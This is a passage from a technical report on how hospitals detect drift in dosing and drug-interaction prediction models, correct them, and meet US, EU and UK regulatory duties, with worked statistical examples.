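Suppose a dosing model has been unbiased and the hospital wants to know whether its predictions now run too high or too low. The number of drug levels needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / bias)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the percentage prediction errors. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a bias of 10 points needs (2.80 × 30 / 10)² = 71 levels. That standard deviation corresponds to an average miss of about 24%, which is realistic for vancomycin in intensive care, where *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations* reports average misses of 23% to 30%.

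For harm that either happens or doesn't, the equivalent formula for a rise from a known rate p₀ to p₁ is

n = ((1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

| Change to detect | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Predicted levels 50% too high, as at Hospital B | 3 levels |
| Predicted levels 10% too high | 71 levels |
| Harm rises from 2% to 3% | 1,750 patients |
| The same, if the old rate is itself an estimate | 3,800 patients before and 3,800 after |
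| The same, with a known old rate, if the records capture a quarter of the harm | 7,100 patients |

The last row matches the share of major bleeds that were recorded for patients with less complete records in the study by Kar and colleagues. A hospital that measures 20 drug levels a week would have 71 in under four weeks. If an alert affects 100 patients a month, reaching 1,750 patients takes about a year and a half, and reaching 7,100 takes almost six years.

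The 71 levels must be independent. A model's prediction errors for the same patient tend to be in the same direction, so repeated levels from one patient add less information than levels from different patients. If each patient contributes three levels and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the hospital needs 142 levels from 48 patients.

### Cumulative-sum charts

These sample sizes suit a single comparison between two periods, but a hospital doesn't know in advance when a model will start to fail. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence as it arrives. It starts at zero, and after each drug level the software updates it:

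new sum = max(0, old sum + error − k)

The allowance k, usually half the bias worth detecting, stops small errors from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit, h. Here are six invented prediction errors, with k = 15 and h = 120:

| Level | Prediction error | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10% | 0 − 10 − 15 = −25, so reset to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +20% | 0 + 20 − 15 | 5 |
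| 3 | +50% | 5 + 50 − 15 | 40 |
| 4 | +35% | 40 + 35 − 15 | 60 |
| 5 | +55% | 60 + 55 − 15 | 100 |
| 6 | +45% | 100 + 45 − 15 | 130 (alarm) |

With a standard deviation of 30, none of these errors is two standard deviations from zero, so a chart that tested each level separately would not have raised an alarm. This chart detects only predictions that are too high, which lead to doses that are too low. A second chart, with the signs of the errors reversed, detects predictions that are too low.

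The values of k and h determine how quickly the chart detects a bias of a given size. The table gives the approximate average number of levels before an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Settings | No bias (false alarm) | 10-point bias | 30-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 15, h = 120 | 340 | 52 | 8 |
| k = 5, h = 240 | 310 | 38 | 10 |

The errors must be calculated from predictions made before the laboratory reported the drug level. Predictions for the first dose also need a separate chart, because Bayesian updating makes later predictions more accurate and can hide a model's poor fit to the population.

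### When the laboratory is wrong

A CUSUM alarm shows that predicted and measured levels disagree, but the measurement may be wrong. Roche recalled a test for the antibiotic gentamicin in Australia in May 2016 because its results were 15–20% too high (Koerbin, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Missed detection of significant positive and negative shifts in gentamicin assay*). A test that is 20% too high gives a result of 12 mg/L when the true level is 10. A correct prediction of 10 then appears 17% too low, and a doctor who trusted the result could cut a correct dose by a sixth.

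The laboratory's routine checks missed the fault. Its control samples gave acceptable results, and the external quality program compared its results with those of other laboratories that used the same faulty reagent. The test returned to use in October with a correction factor that made it read 20% low for five months, until a second recall.

Koerbin and colleagues then applied a moving average of 100 patient results to the stored data. It would have flagged the first fault on March 20, two months before the recall. At another laboratory, it would have flagged the fault six months before the recall. It missed the second fault at both laboratories because gentamicin levels vary so much between patients that the chart's limits were wide. Tracking a dosing model's prediction errors might reveal such faults sooner, since the model already accounts for each patient's dose and kidney function.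 Doctors who reviewed a year of cases reported no adverse effects from either fault.

Hospitals can run such checks for other drugs too. *Long-Term Monitoring of Everolimus Concentrations in Routine Clinical Practice* (Larsson, Hamberg and Eriksson, 2026) evaluated 9,089 patient results for everolimus, a transplant and cancer drug, at a Swedish hospital as a supplementary check on the laboratory's methods.

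### Which patients have their levels measured

Doctors order more drug-level tests for unstable patients, so the prediction errors a hospital observes don't represent all the patients it doses. In an invented example, a model is accurate for 150 stable patients but predicts levels 40% too high for 50 unstable ones. Its average error across all 200 patients is 10%.

| Patients | Share tested | Levels | Average error |
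|---|---|---|---|
| 150 stable | 20% | 30 | 0% |
| 50 unstable | 80% | 40 | +40% |
| All tested | 35% | 70 | +22.9% |

The observed error is more than twice the true error, and it can change even when the model stays the same. If doctors halve their testing of stable patients, the average observed error rises to 29%, and a CUSUM chart could raise a false alarm.

Weighting corrects this if the reason for testing is on record. Each stable patient's level counts five times (1 / 0.2) and each unstable patient's counts 1.25 times (1 / 0.8), which brings the average back to 10%. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons for testing or for a group that nobody tests. Measuring levels in a small random sample of patients avoids both problems but requires some extra blood tests.

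*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes verification bias, in which a test's result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination that would show whether the test was right. Dosing software can cause the same bias if doctors order drug levels mainly when its recommendation looks odd.

### Monitoring calibration

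A model that predicts a risk, such as the risk of bleeding, can only be checked across groups of patients. A common method fits a line to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event:

log-odds of the true risk = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

A well-calibrated model has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 11%, and a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 82%. A negative intercept with a slope of 1 means every predicted risk is too high.

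Calibration often fails while AUROC holds steady. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, compared seven types of model on admissions to US veterans' hospitals. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk of kidney injury or death, but all increasingly overestimated the risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the incidence of kidney injury in these data fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. It also describes EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. EuroSCORE's average prediction rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the observed death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

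Davis later helped build an automatic detector for such drift. It keeps a calibration curve up to date and raises an alarm when recent calibration errors become larger than earlier ones. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models trained on 2013 data, using records of 1.6 million operations on veterans from 2014 to 2023. The detector led to two recalibrations of the death model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model.

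A detector that monitors the whole population can miss a decline in one group. The original pneumonia model lost more accuracy in Black patients than in white patients, and the recalibrations did not close the gap. Separate charts for each group would show such a decline, but they would take longer to detect it because each would include fewer patients.

The newest evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), which followed four models in live use at one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. None of the models was for dosing or drug interactions, and nobody changed them during the study. Each cell in the table below gives the figures before launch, in the first six months and afterwards.

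| What the model predicts | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

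In the first six months, the slope fell by 0.13 for the first two models, but a hospital that watched only AUROC would have seen almost no sign of it. The scan-based model also lost ranking ability early, so a hospital needs to watch both measures.

Drift can also affect only the calibration intercept. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of Polish intensive-care patients, a model's AUROC and calibration slope remained stable on later patients, but it began to overpredict deaths.

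The number of patients in each check affects how quickly drift becomes visible. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system for COVID-19 patients that checks calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and repeats the check after every 500 new patients. If a change begins just after one check, only a quarter of the patients in the next check reflect it.

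The slopes in Kopanitsa's study may also have fallen because the first two models sent warnings to staff. If staff then prevented some of the predicted events, the models would look overconfident even if their predictions had been right. How often staff acknowledged or overrode sepsis alerts had little association with the slope, but that rate doesn't show whether treatment changed the outcome.

### Why a good warning looks false

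Alert feedback is the effect by which acting on a warning changes the outcome used to judge that warning. It works as follows:

1. A doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient on warfarin, and the software warns of bleeding.
2. The doctor chooses a different antibiotic.
3. The patient doesn't bleed.
4. The record shows a warning with no bleed after it, which looks the same as a false alarm.

Dosing models largely avoid this problem. If a doctor changes the dose, the software can still predict the drug level for the dose the patient actually received, and the laboratory can test that prediction by measuring the level.

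In an invented example, 1,000 patients trigger an alert. If they all kept taking both drugs, 16% of the 500 frail patients and 4% of the 500 others would bleed, or 10% overall. Changing one of the drugs lowers the risk to 2% in both groups. Doctors make the change for 90% of the frail patients and 30% of the others.

| Patients | Number | Bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Drug changed | 600 | 12 |
| Alert overridden, frail | 50 | 8 |
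| Alert overridden, not frail | 350 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 |

The alert seems to be right 3.4% of the time instead of 10%. If doctors followed every alert, the figure would be 2%, so the more harm the alert prevents, the less accurate it looks. A hospital that judged its alerts by this figure might switch off one of the most useful ones. A model retrained on these records could also learn that the drug combination is nearly safe.

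Alert feedback also hides real degradation. Suppose an update adds so many minor interactions that the risk among flagged patients halves, to 8% for the frail and 2% for the others. If nobody acted on the alerts, the observed rate would match the true rate, which falls from 10% to 5%, and detecting the change would take about 240 patients. Because people do act on them, the observed rate falls only from 3.4% to 2.3%, which takes about 1,900 patients to detect.

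Missed interactions don't have this problem, because a warning that never appears can't change what the doctor does. They are still hard to count, because one can be identified only if the hospital recorded both the second drug and the harm.

### Ways around alert feedback

The table compares four remedies with the plain count, using the same 1,000 patients. For silent running and random withholding, it assumes that doctors don't notice the interaction by themselves.

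| Method | Estimated risk (true risk 10%) | Main bias or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Count bleeds after all alerts | 3.4% | Treatment hides the harm |
| Use only overridden alerts | 5.5% | Doctors override more often when the risk is low |
| Weight the overridden alerts | 10% | Wrong if doctors act on facts missing from the record |
| Silent running | 10% | No patient gets the benefit of a warning |
| Withhold alerts at random | 10% | Some patients lose protection |

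Overridden alerts are common, as the pharmacy data from Sragow and colleagues showed. But an overridden alert can still affect the patient's outcome, because the doctor may keep both drugs and order extra blood tests.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring only untreated patients can still work if treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded facts are alike, or if they differ by an amount that stays constant over time. In the second case, the estimated risk is wrong, but a change in it still indicates that something has changed.

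In the simulations, the chart took longer to detect a change when clinicians trusted the model too much. If they treated nearly everyone with a high predicted risk, few such patients remained untreated, so a change concentrated among them was hard to detect quickly. The chance of detection also fell by 30% when clinicians changed how they chose patients for treatment just as the model's performance declined.

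Causal adjustment weights the patients whose alerts were overridden so that they represent all patients. Doctors overrode the alert for 10% of frail patients and 70% of the others, so each frail patient with an overridden alert counts as 10 patients and each of the others as 1.43. The weighted number of bleeds is 8 × 10 + 14 × 1.43 = 100, which gives the correct bleeding rate of 10%.

This method needs some overrides in every group. If doctors overrode the alert for only 1% of frail patients, five people would represent 500, and a single bleed would move the overall estimate by 10 percentage points. Doctors follow better models more consistently, so this problem is more common with better models. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that causal monitoring relies on being able to identify the model's own effect.

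The 2023 study by Feng and colleagues compared six adjusted procedures with an unadjusted one on simulated hospital readmissions. The unadjusted procedure was the fastest to detect a change that affected all patients, but among the slowest in other cases. The most powerful procedures checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any chosen group, and they didn't need weights. They can be harder to interpret, because an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was never well calibrated.

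In **silent running**, the software calculates its warnings but shows them to nobody. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends this before launch, to test data availability, timing, calibration and the number of alerts. It suits a new alert whose value is still unproven. It is hard to justify for an established alert, because the hospital would knowingly hide warnings about dangerous combinations. If a new version runs silently beside the old one, doctors still act on the old version's warnings, which can change the patient outcomes being measured.

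In **random withholding**, the hospital hides a random share of the alerts and compares outcomes. This gives the fairest comparison, but in the example it would cause 66 extra bleeds for every 1,000 alerts withheld. Withholding alerts for the 240 patients needed to detect a halving of the risk would cause about 16 extra bleeds if the alert still worked as well as before. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical considerations can restrict the use of such untreated groups.

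Withholding a warning is therefore unacceptable for a combination known to be dangerous. It is defensible for minor alerts that doctors nearly always override, where the hospital doesn't know whether the warning helps and the interruptions have drawbacks. In the readmission simulations, randomization sped up detection when the risk changed under the treatment that doctors rarely chose, but slowed it when the risk changed under the more common one.

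For severe interactions, weighted results from overridden alerts are probably the best available evidence, provided that the hospital records why doctors overrode them.

### How long detection takes in practice

A limited search found no published case in which a hospital used patient outcomes to detect that a deployed dosing or medication-risk model was degrading. In the closest cases from live use, staff reacted to the number of alerts. Intensive-care clinicians at the University Hospital of Bern reported that a system for predicting circulatory and respiratory failure often raised alarms right after admission. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), the hospital confirmed the pattern in logs from 212 admissions and stopped sending doctors alerts from the first hour after admission. Davis and colleagues mention a sepsis model that was temporarily switched off after its alerts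 rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Laboratory cultures can show within days whether predicted antibiotic resistance was real. Even so, *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a review of models that predict resistance, identifies only one study that measured drift prospectively, and that study found drift.

The closest medication example with a measured detection delay is a retrospective simulation by Feng and colleagues (2022). They used the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco to test a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Doctors use such predictions to decide who gets anti-nausea drugs, so the model is subject to alert feedback. The researchers trained the model on data up to May 2019, then ran a CUSUM chart on later patients as if the model were in use. They counted anyone who received at least two anti-nausea drugs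 as treated.

The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further. They could not identify the cause. The anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health.

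## Correcting a degraded model, and who is responsible for it

An alarm shows that a dosing or interaction model may have become less accurate, but not how to fix it. The right correction depends on the cause, and US law often leaves it to the hospital to find that cause.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Butler and colleagues sort data shifts by their source. The patients may change, the hospital may measure or treat them differently, or the meaning of a recorded term may change. For example, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or respiratory distress. Any of these changes can cause the same loss of accuracy, but each needs a different repair.

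| What has changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's code | Amiodarone goes from 40 to 7099 | Repair the code list and leave the model alone |
| A laboratory test, by a known factor | Creatinine results drop by 12% | Convert new results to the old scale |
| All predictions, by the same proportion | Predicted levels are 20% too high in every kind of patient | Shift the intercept |
| The spread of predicted risks | High risks are too high and low risks too low | Recalibrate the slope |
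| The effect of particular inputs | Kidney function now predicts clearance less well | Refit the model on local patients |
| The patient population, and other models exist | A general hospital opens a burns unit | Choose another model or average several |
| Something the record leaves out | A new form of dialysis | Record it, or withdraw the tool for those patients |

Recalibrating a model to make up for a broken code spreads the error to patients who never had it. In the earlier warfarin example, a calculator that missed the patient's amiodarone gave a dose 20% too high. If 10% of patients take amiodarone, the average dose is about 2% too high. Cutting every dose by 2% brings the average error to zero, but amiodarone users still get 18% too much, and everyone else now gets 2% too little.

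### Shifting and rescaling the predictions

Suppose a vancomycin model predicts levels 20% too high in every patient. An intercept correction divides each predicted level by 1.2, which is the same as subtracting a constant from its logarithm. The level during a steady infusion is the hourly dose divided by clearance, so the correction also multiplies the model's clearance by 1.2. For a patient with an assumed clearance of 3 liters an hour, the corrected estimate is 3.6. The daily dose calculated for a target exposure of 480 mg·h/L rises from 1,440 to 1,728 mg, and the patient's true exposure rises from 400 to 480 mg·h/L.

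The correction needs few patients because it estimates only one number. If the errors have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 36 independent levels are enough to estimate the average error to within about 10 points.

The same correction can do harm when opposite errors partly cancel in the average. In this invented example, the model predicts levels 60% too high in half the patients and 20% too low in the other half, so the average error is again 20%.

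| Patients | Error before | Error after dividing by 1.2 | True exposure before | True exposure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast clearance | +60% | +33% | 300 | 360 |
| Slow clearance | −20% | −33% | 600 | 720 |
| Average | +20% | 0% | 450 | 540 |

The average error is now zero, but the slow-clearance patients have gone from the upper limit of the usual range to well above it, where kidney damage becomes more likely. A chart of the average error would make the correction look successful. Separate corrections of 1.6 and 0.8 would fix both groups, but only if the record shows which group each patient belongs to and the hospital has enough measured drug levels from each group.

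For a model that predicts a risk, the equivalent correction shifts the log-odds. EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, predicted an average death rate of 7.6% when the true rate was 2.8%. Multiplying every patient's odds of death by about 0.35 would bring the average prediction roughly in line with the true rate, and would lower a predicted risk of 20% to 8%. If the predictions are also too extreme, the hospital can adjust each one using the calibration line described earlier, which also corrects the slope.

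Neither correction changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive, so a model that can no longer tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones needs refitting or replacing.

### Refitting on local patients

Refitting changes the weights on individual inputs, so it needs more data. A hospital with few patients can limit how far the weights move. Londschien and colleagues do this for linear models by minimizing

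sum of squared errors on local patients + α × (new weights − old weights)²

A large α keeps the model close to the original, and a small one gives the local data more influence. This resembles Bayesian updating for one patient, with the outside model in place of the population values. Suppose a model has a single input whose old weight is 1.0, and the local data alone would give 0.5. If the local data and the penalty count equally, the new weight is 0.75. With three times as many similar local patients, it is about 0.63.

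Londschien and colleagues tested when it is worthwhile to refit an outside model to local patients, on tasks that included predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead. With very few local patients, the outside model did best unchanged. With more, refitting it did best, and with a large number, a model trained only on local patients beat both. The numbers of patients at which the best choice changed depended heavily on the hospital. For a children's intensive-care unit in China, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on six large databases from the United States and Europe. They also cite an earlier result that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

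### Retraining on data the model has shaped

Retraining on recent records can entrench a model's errors, because those records include the effects of the model's advice. In the earlier example of alert feedback, a drug combination with a 10% risk of bleeding appeared to have a risk of 3.4%. If the software warns only of risks above 5%, a model retrained on those records would stop warning. The bleeding rate would then rise toward 10% until the next retraining restored the alert.

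Dosing models that learn from prescriptions have a slower version of the problem. Suppose the right dose is 1,000 mg and the model recommends 1,200 mg. Doctors accept the recommendation for 90% of patients and give the right dose to the rest, so the average prescription is 1,180 mg, and the retrained model recommends that dose. After seven rounds of retraining on the latest prescriptions, the model still recommends 1,096 mg. The acceptance rate stays at 90% throughout, which would look reassuring on a monitoring report even though the recommended dose is still too high.

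A dosing model that learns from measured drug levels largely avoids this problem. For models that must learn from decisions or outcomes, the hospital should record what advice the clinician saw and whether they followed it, because otherwise nobody can later separate the clinician's judgment from the model's advice.

### Choosing or averaging several models

Hospitals often have several published models to choose from. Lee, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Machine Learning Classification to Improve the Performance of Vancomycin Therapeutic Drug Monitoring*, tested whether software could choose one for each patient. They simulated 100,000 patients with each of nine published vancomycin models. They then trained a classifier to identify which model had generated each patient, using the ratios between each model's predictions and the patient's measured levels.

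The classifier picked the right one of nine options 20.8% of the time with one drug level at steady state, and 71.6% of the time with hourly levels after the first dose. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. Ordinary wards don't take blood every hour, so the lower figure is closer to practice.

The harder test used 4,000 simulated patients from four other models, some representing patients with burns or on dialysis. The table gives the typical error in predicted exposure (relative root mean square) after the software updated each model with the measured levels.

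| Method | One level, first dose | One level, steady state | Two levels, steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier picks one model | 38.2% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| Classifier weights all nine | 33.9% | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Plain average of all nine | 32.5% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Best single model | 27.0% | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| Worst single model | 49.1% | 40.3% | 33.7% |

After the first dose, with one measured drug level, the plain average beat the classifier. At steady state, the three methods were almost equal with one level, and the classifier was slightly better with two. All three protected patients from the worst model, which is the main argument for averaging. But the best single model beat them in every column, so a hospital that can test the candidates on its own past patients may do better that way than by relying on automatic selection.

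Lee and colleagues also tried weighting the models by how well each fitted the patient's levels:

weight = e^(−misfit/2) / sum of e^(−misfit/2) over all models

Two models with misfits of 4 and 6 would get weights of 73% and 27%. On the unfamiliar patients, this simpler method beat the classifier when only one or two levels were available. The experiment used only simulated patients, each of whom followed a published model exactly, and real patients may not follow any of these models.

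A hospital can use measured similarity between patient groups to guide the choice. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of patients from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had undergone surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A model from one group tended to be better calibrated in another when the two groups' average outcomes were closer, with rank correlations of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The hospital needs its own outcomes to make this comparison, and the daptomycin test showed that a label is a poor substitute for them.

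### Passing unusual cases to a clinician

A refusal rule stops the software from giving advice when that advice is likely to be wrong. The rule can apply when a required input is missing or too old, a patient lies outside the range of the training data, or several models give conflicting results. The case then goes to a pharmacist or doctor.

A hypothetical hospital doses 1,000 patients a month, and the model would make a serious error in 60 of them. Each referral takes a pharmacist ten minutes.

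| Rule | Referred | Errors among them | Errors that get through | Pharmacist time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 hours |
| Moderate | 200 | 40 | 20 | 33 hours |
| Strict | 400 | 50 | 10 | 67 hours |

The moderate rule refers five patients for every error it catches. The strict rule catches ten more errors but refers 20 more patients for each one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the pharmacists would otherwise be doing and how dangerous the drug is.

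Some errors get past any rule of this kind. If nobody recorded a patient's blood thinner, the patient appears not to be taking one, and a plausible but wrong weight passes a range check. The fast-clearing patients at Hospital B in the earlier example had ordinary records, so such a rule would not have flagged them. Rules based on the model's own uncertainty also fail when its uncertainty estimates are wrong, as with the tacrolimus model described earlier, whose intervals were unreliable.

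A referral also protects the patient only if the reviewer can do better than the software. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, has questioned how much protection a nominal human review gives. According to the trade publication Health Data Management (2026), a hospital needs to know what the reviewer should check and to audit whether the check works. For a dosing tool, the audit could count how often pharmacists catch errors that drug levels later confirm.

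### Training for robustness in advance

Developers can also try to build a model that needs less correction. Anchor regression, described earlier, penalizes a model whose average error differs between groups of patients. Londschien and colleagues trained such models on some of their nine intensive-care databases and tested them on others. When they predicted creatinine with decision trees, the squared error fell by around 1% for four of the databases and 3% for the Chinese children's hospital. The 3% reduction lowers the typical error by only about 1.5%.

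They argue that these gains are larger than they look. For some databases, a hospital would need about twice as many local patients to match the improved model as to match the ordinary one. But that comparison uses the best penalty strength, which a developer can't know in advance. When they chose the penalty in their usual way, by testing on one left-out database at a time, it was too weak for the most unusual hospitals, which had the most to gain. Accuracy also differed between databases by much more than anchor regression improved it.

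Earlier evidence is less favorable still. Londschien and colleagues cite three large comparisons, from 2021, 2022 and 2024, in which robust training methods often failed to beat simple baselines. Their own results are a partial exception, but they describe accuracy at new hospitals as rather poor even with these methods. Robust training is worth trying when the code and data are already available, but it doesn't replace local testing.

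Butler and colleagues propose deciding before training which relations are likely to hold. Developers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then add a marker for anything that differs between hospitals, with arrows to whatever it changes. For tacrolimus, a hospital's antifungal policy changes how many patients take voriconazole, and voriconazole lowers clearance. The policy has no direct arrow to clearance, so a model with voriconazole as an input should stay accurate if the policy changes. Without that input, a policy change can distort every prediction. Developers can use the diagram to see which field to add, but its accuracy depends on their knowledge of the clinic.

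Another option is to train for a broader population. Bertsimas and colleagues weighted each training patient by their risk group's share of the general population, estimated from a meta-analysis, divided by that group's share of the training data. If high-risk patients make up half of the training data but a quarter of the population, each counts as half a patient. This improved calibration in most of their tests without much effect on ranking. But a model that is best on average can still be a poor choice for a particular hospital.

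### Which tools count as medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must:

1. not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or sensor;
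2. work from medical information, such as laboratory results and clinical guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA lists interaction and allergy warnings as examples that meet the third criterion. The table applies the criteria to the kinds of tool covered here. Except where FDA states a point directly, the table is an interpretation, not an official ruling.

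| Tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alert from a curated database | Not a device | The prescriber can check the source and decide |
| Calculator that gives a pharmacist one dose | Uncertain | A single specific output normally fails the third criterion, but FDA makes an exception |
| Insulin dosing from a continuous glucose monitor | Device | Continuous readings are a pattern |
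| Warfarin dosing from raw genetic sequence data | Device | A genetic sequence is a pattern |
| Dosing in an emergency | Device | The clinician has no time to review the basis |
| Dose advice given directly to patients | Device | The user isn't a health professional |

The exception matters most for dosing. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, but it doesn't mention a calculated dose when discussing this exception. A vancomycin program that uses one or two separate blood levels probably meets the first criterion, since FDA treats single test results as medical information.

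An alert based on a machine-learned prediction could have a different status from one based on published evidence, because FDA expects the information behind a recommendation to come from well-understood and accepted sources. A prediction alone may not qualify. A service that renewed prescriptions without a clinician's review would also appear to fail the third criterion, and Utah's waiver doesn't change the federal definition.

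For software outside the device rules, FDA recommends telling users which inputs the tool needs, what patients it was tested on, and whether a patient's data are missing or unexpected. This is close to the refusal rule described above, except that the software may still give its advice. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the fourth criterion in other ways. FDA's device rules don't require vendors to monitor tools that aren't devices, so the hospital has to monitor them itself or require the vendor to do so in the contract.

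### Updating and monitoring regulated tools

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized device usually needs FDA's permission again, which discourages frequent recalibration. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer can include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in its application. Once FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For AI software, FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks.

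A plan for a vancomycin program might let the manufacturer re-estimate clearance from new drug levels if the error in a separate group of patients stayed below a stated limit. It would not ordinarily cover a new use, such as extending an adult model to newborns. The plan is the manufacturer's, so it does not permit a hospital to alter the device on its own.

FDA still lacks a national system for checking how these devices perform in use. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) points out that the agency built its frameworks for devices that don't change. In 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, and the American Hospital Association responded with its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association told FDA that existing frameworks don't yet fully account for model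 drift, and it is also concerned about adoption in rural and safety-net hospitals. *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation* (Edwards, 2026) reports that FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August 2026.

The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, which Schabacker announced on November 18, 2026, at a conference in Las Vegas. ECRI (2026) followed with a press release on December 3. ECRI will help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use and is looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker gave no contract value, timetable or hospital names. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that ECRI will analyze more than 12 months of data for public dashboards. If data collection starts after recruitment ends, full results can't appear before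 2028.

The contract concerns medical devices, so it would probably leave out most interaction alerts. ECRI's incident-reporting network is broader, because ECRI invites reports about any AI tool that may have contributed to an error in care. But people can report only the failures they notice, and nobody noticed the missing thyroid alerts in Boston for more than three years.

Other federal rules may become looser. ECRI's *AI resources* says the proposed HTI-5 rule would remove more than half of the certification criteria for health records software, including requirements on decision support, but not the interaction check. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic hospitals build and use themselves. He argues that such models should be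 neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### Duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law counts more of these tools as devices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *Snitem* case that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor each device throughout its life, report serious incidents and correct faults.

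The EU's AI Act will add duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. Hospitals will have to monitor how the system works, assign trained people to oversee it, and make sure that the input data they control suit its purpose. If they suspect a serious risk, they will have to suspend its use and tell the provider. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

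In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. In England, the health service's safety standard DCB0160 separately requires organizations that deploy health software, such as hospitals, to assess and manage its clinical risks.

### Whether hospitals check their models

Evidence on hospital practice comes mainly from surveys. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2,425 responses to the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey. Sixty-five percent of the hospitals used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked it for bias.

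Hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger system were more likely to have tested their models locally. Most hospitals using models had bought them from their records software supplier. The hospitals with the fewest resources therefore relied most on tests done elsewhere. A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found that checking was more common, with about four in five users evaluating accuracy and a similar share monitoring models after launch.

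Both surveys probably overstate how well hospitals monitor dosing and interaction tools. The hospitals described their own practice, and one check of one model could count as an evaluation. The questions covered all predictive models, including those for billing and scheduling. Many hospitals may not think of an interaction database or a warfarin formula as a predictive model. Few of the chief medical information officers in the earlier survey had found a malfunction by reviewing alert reports.

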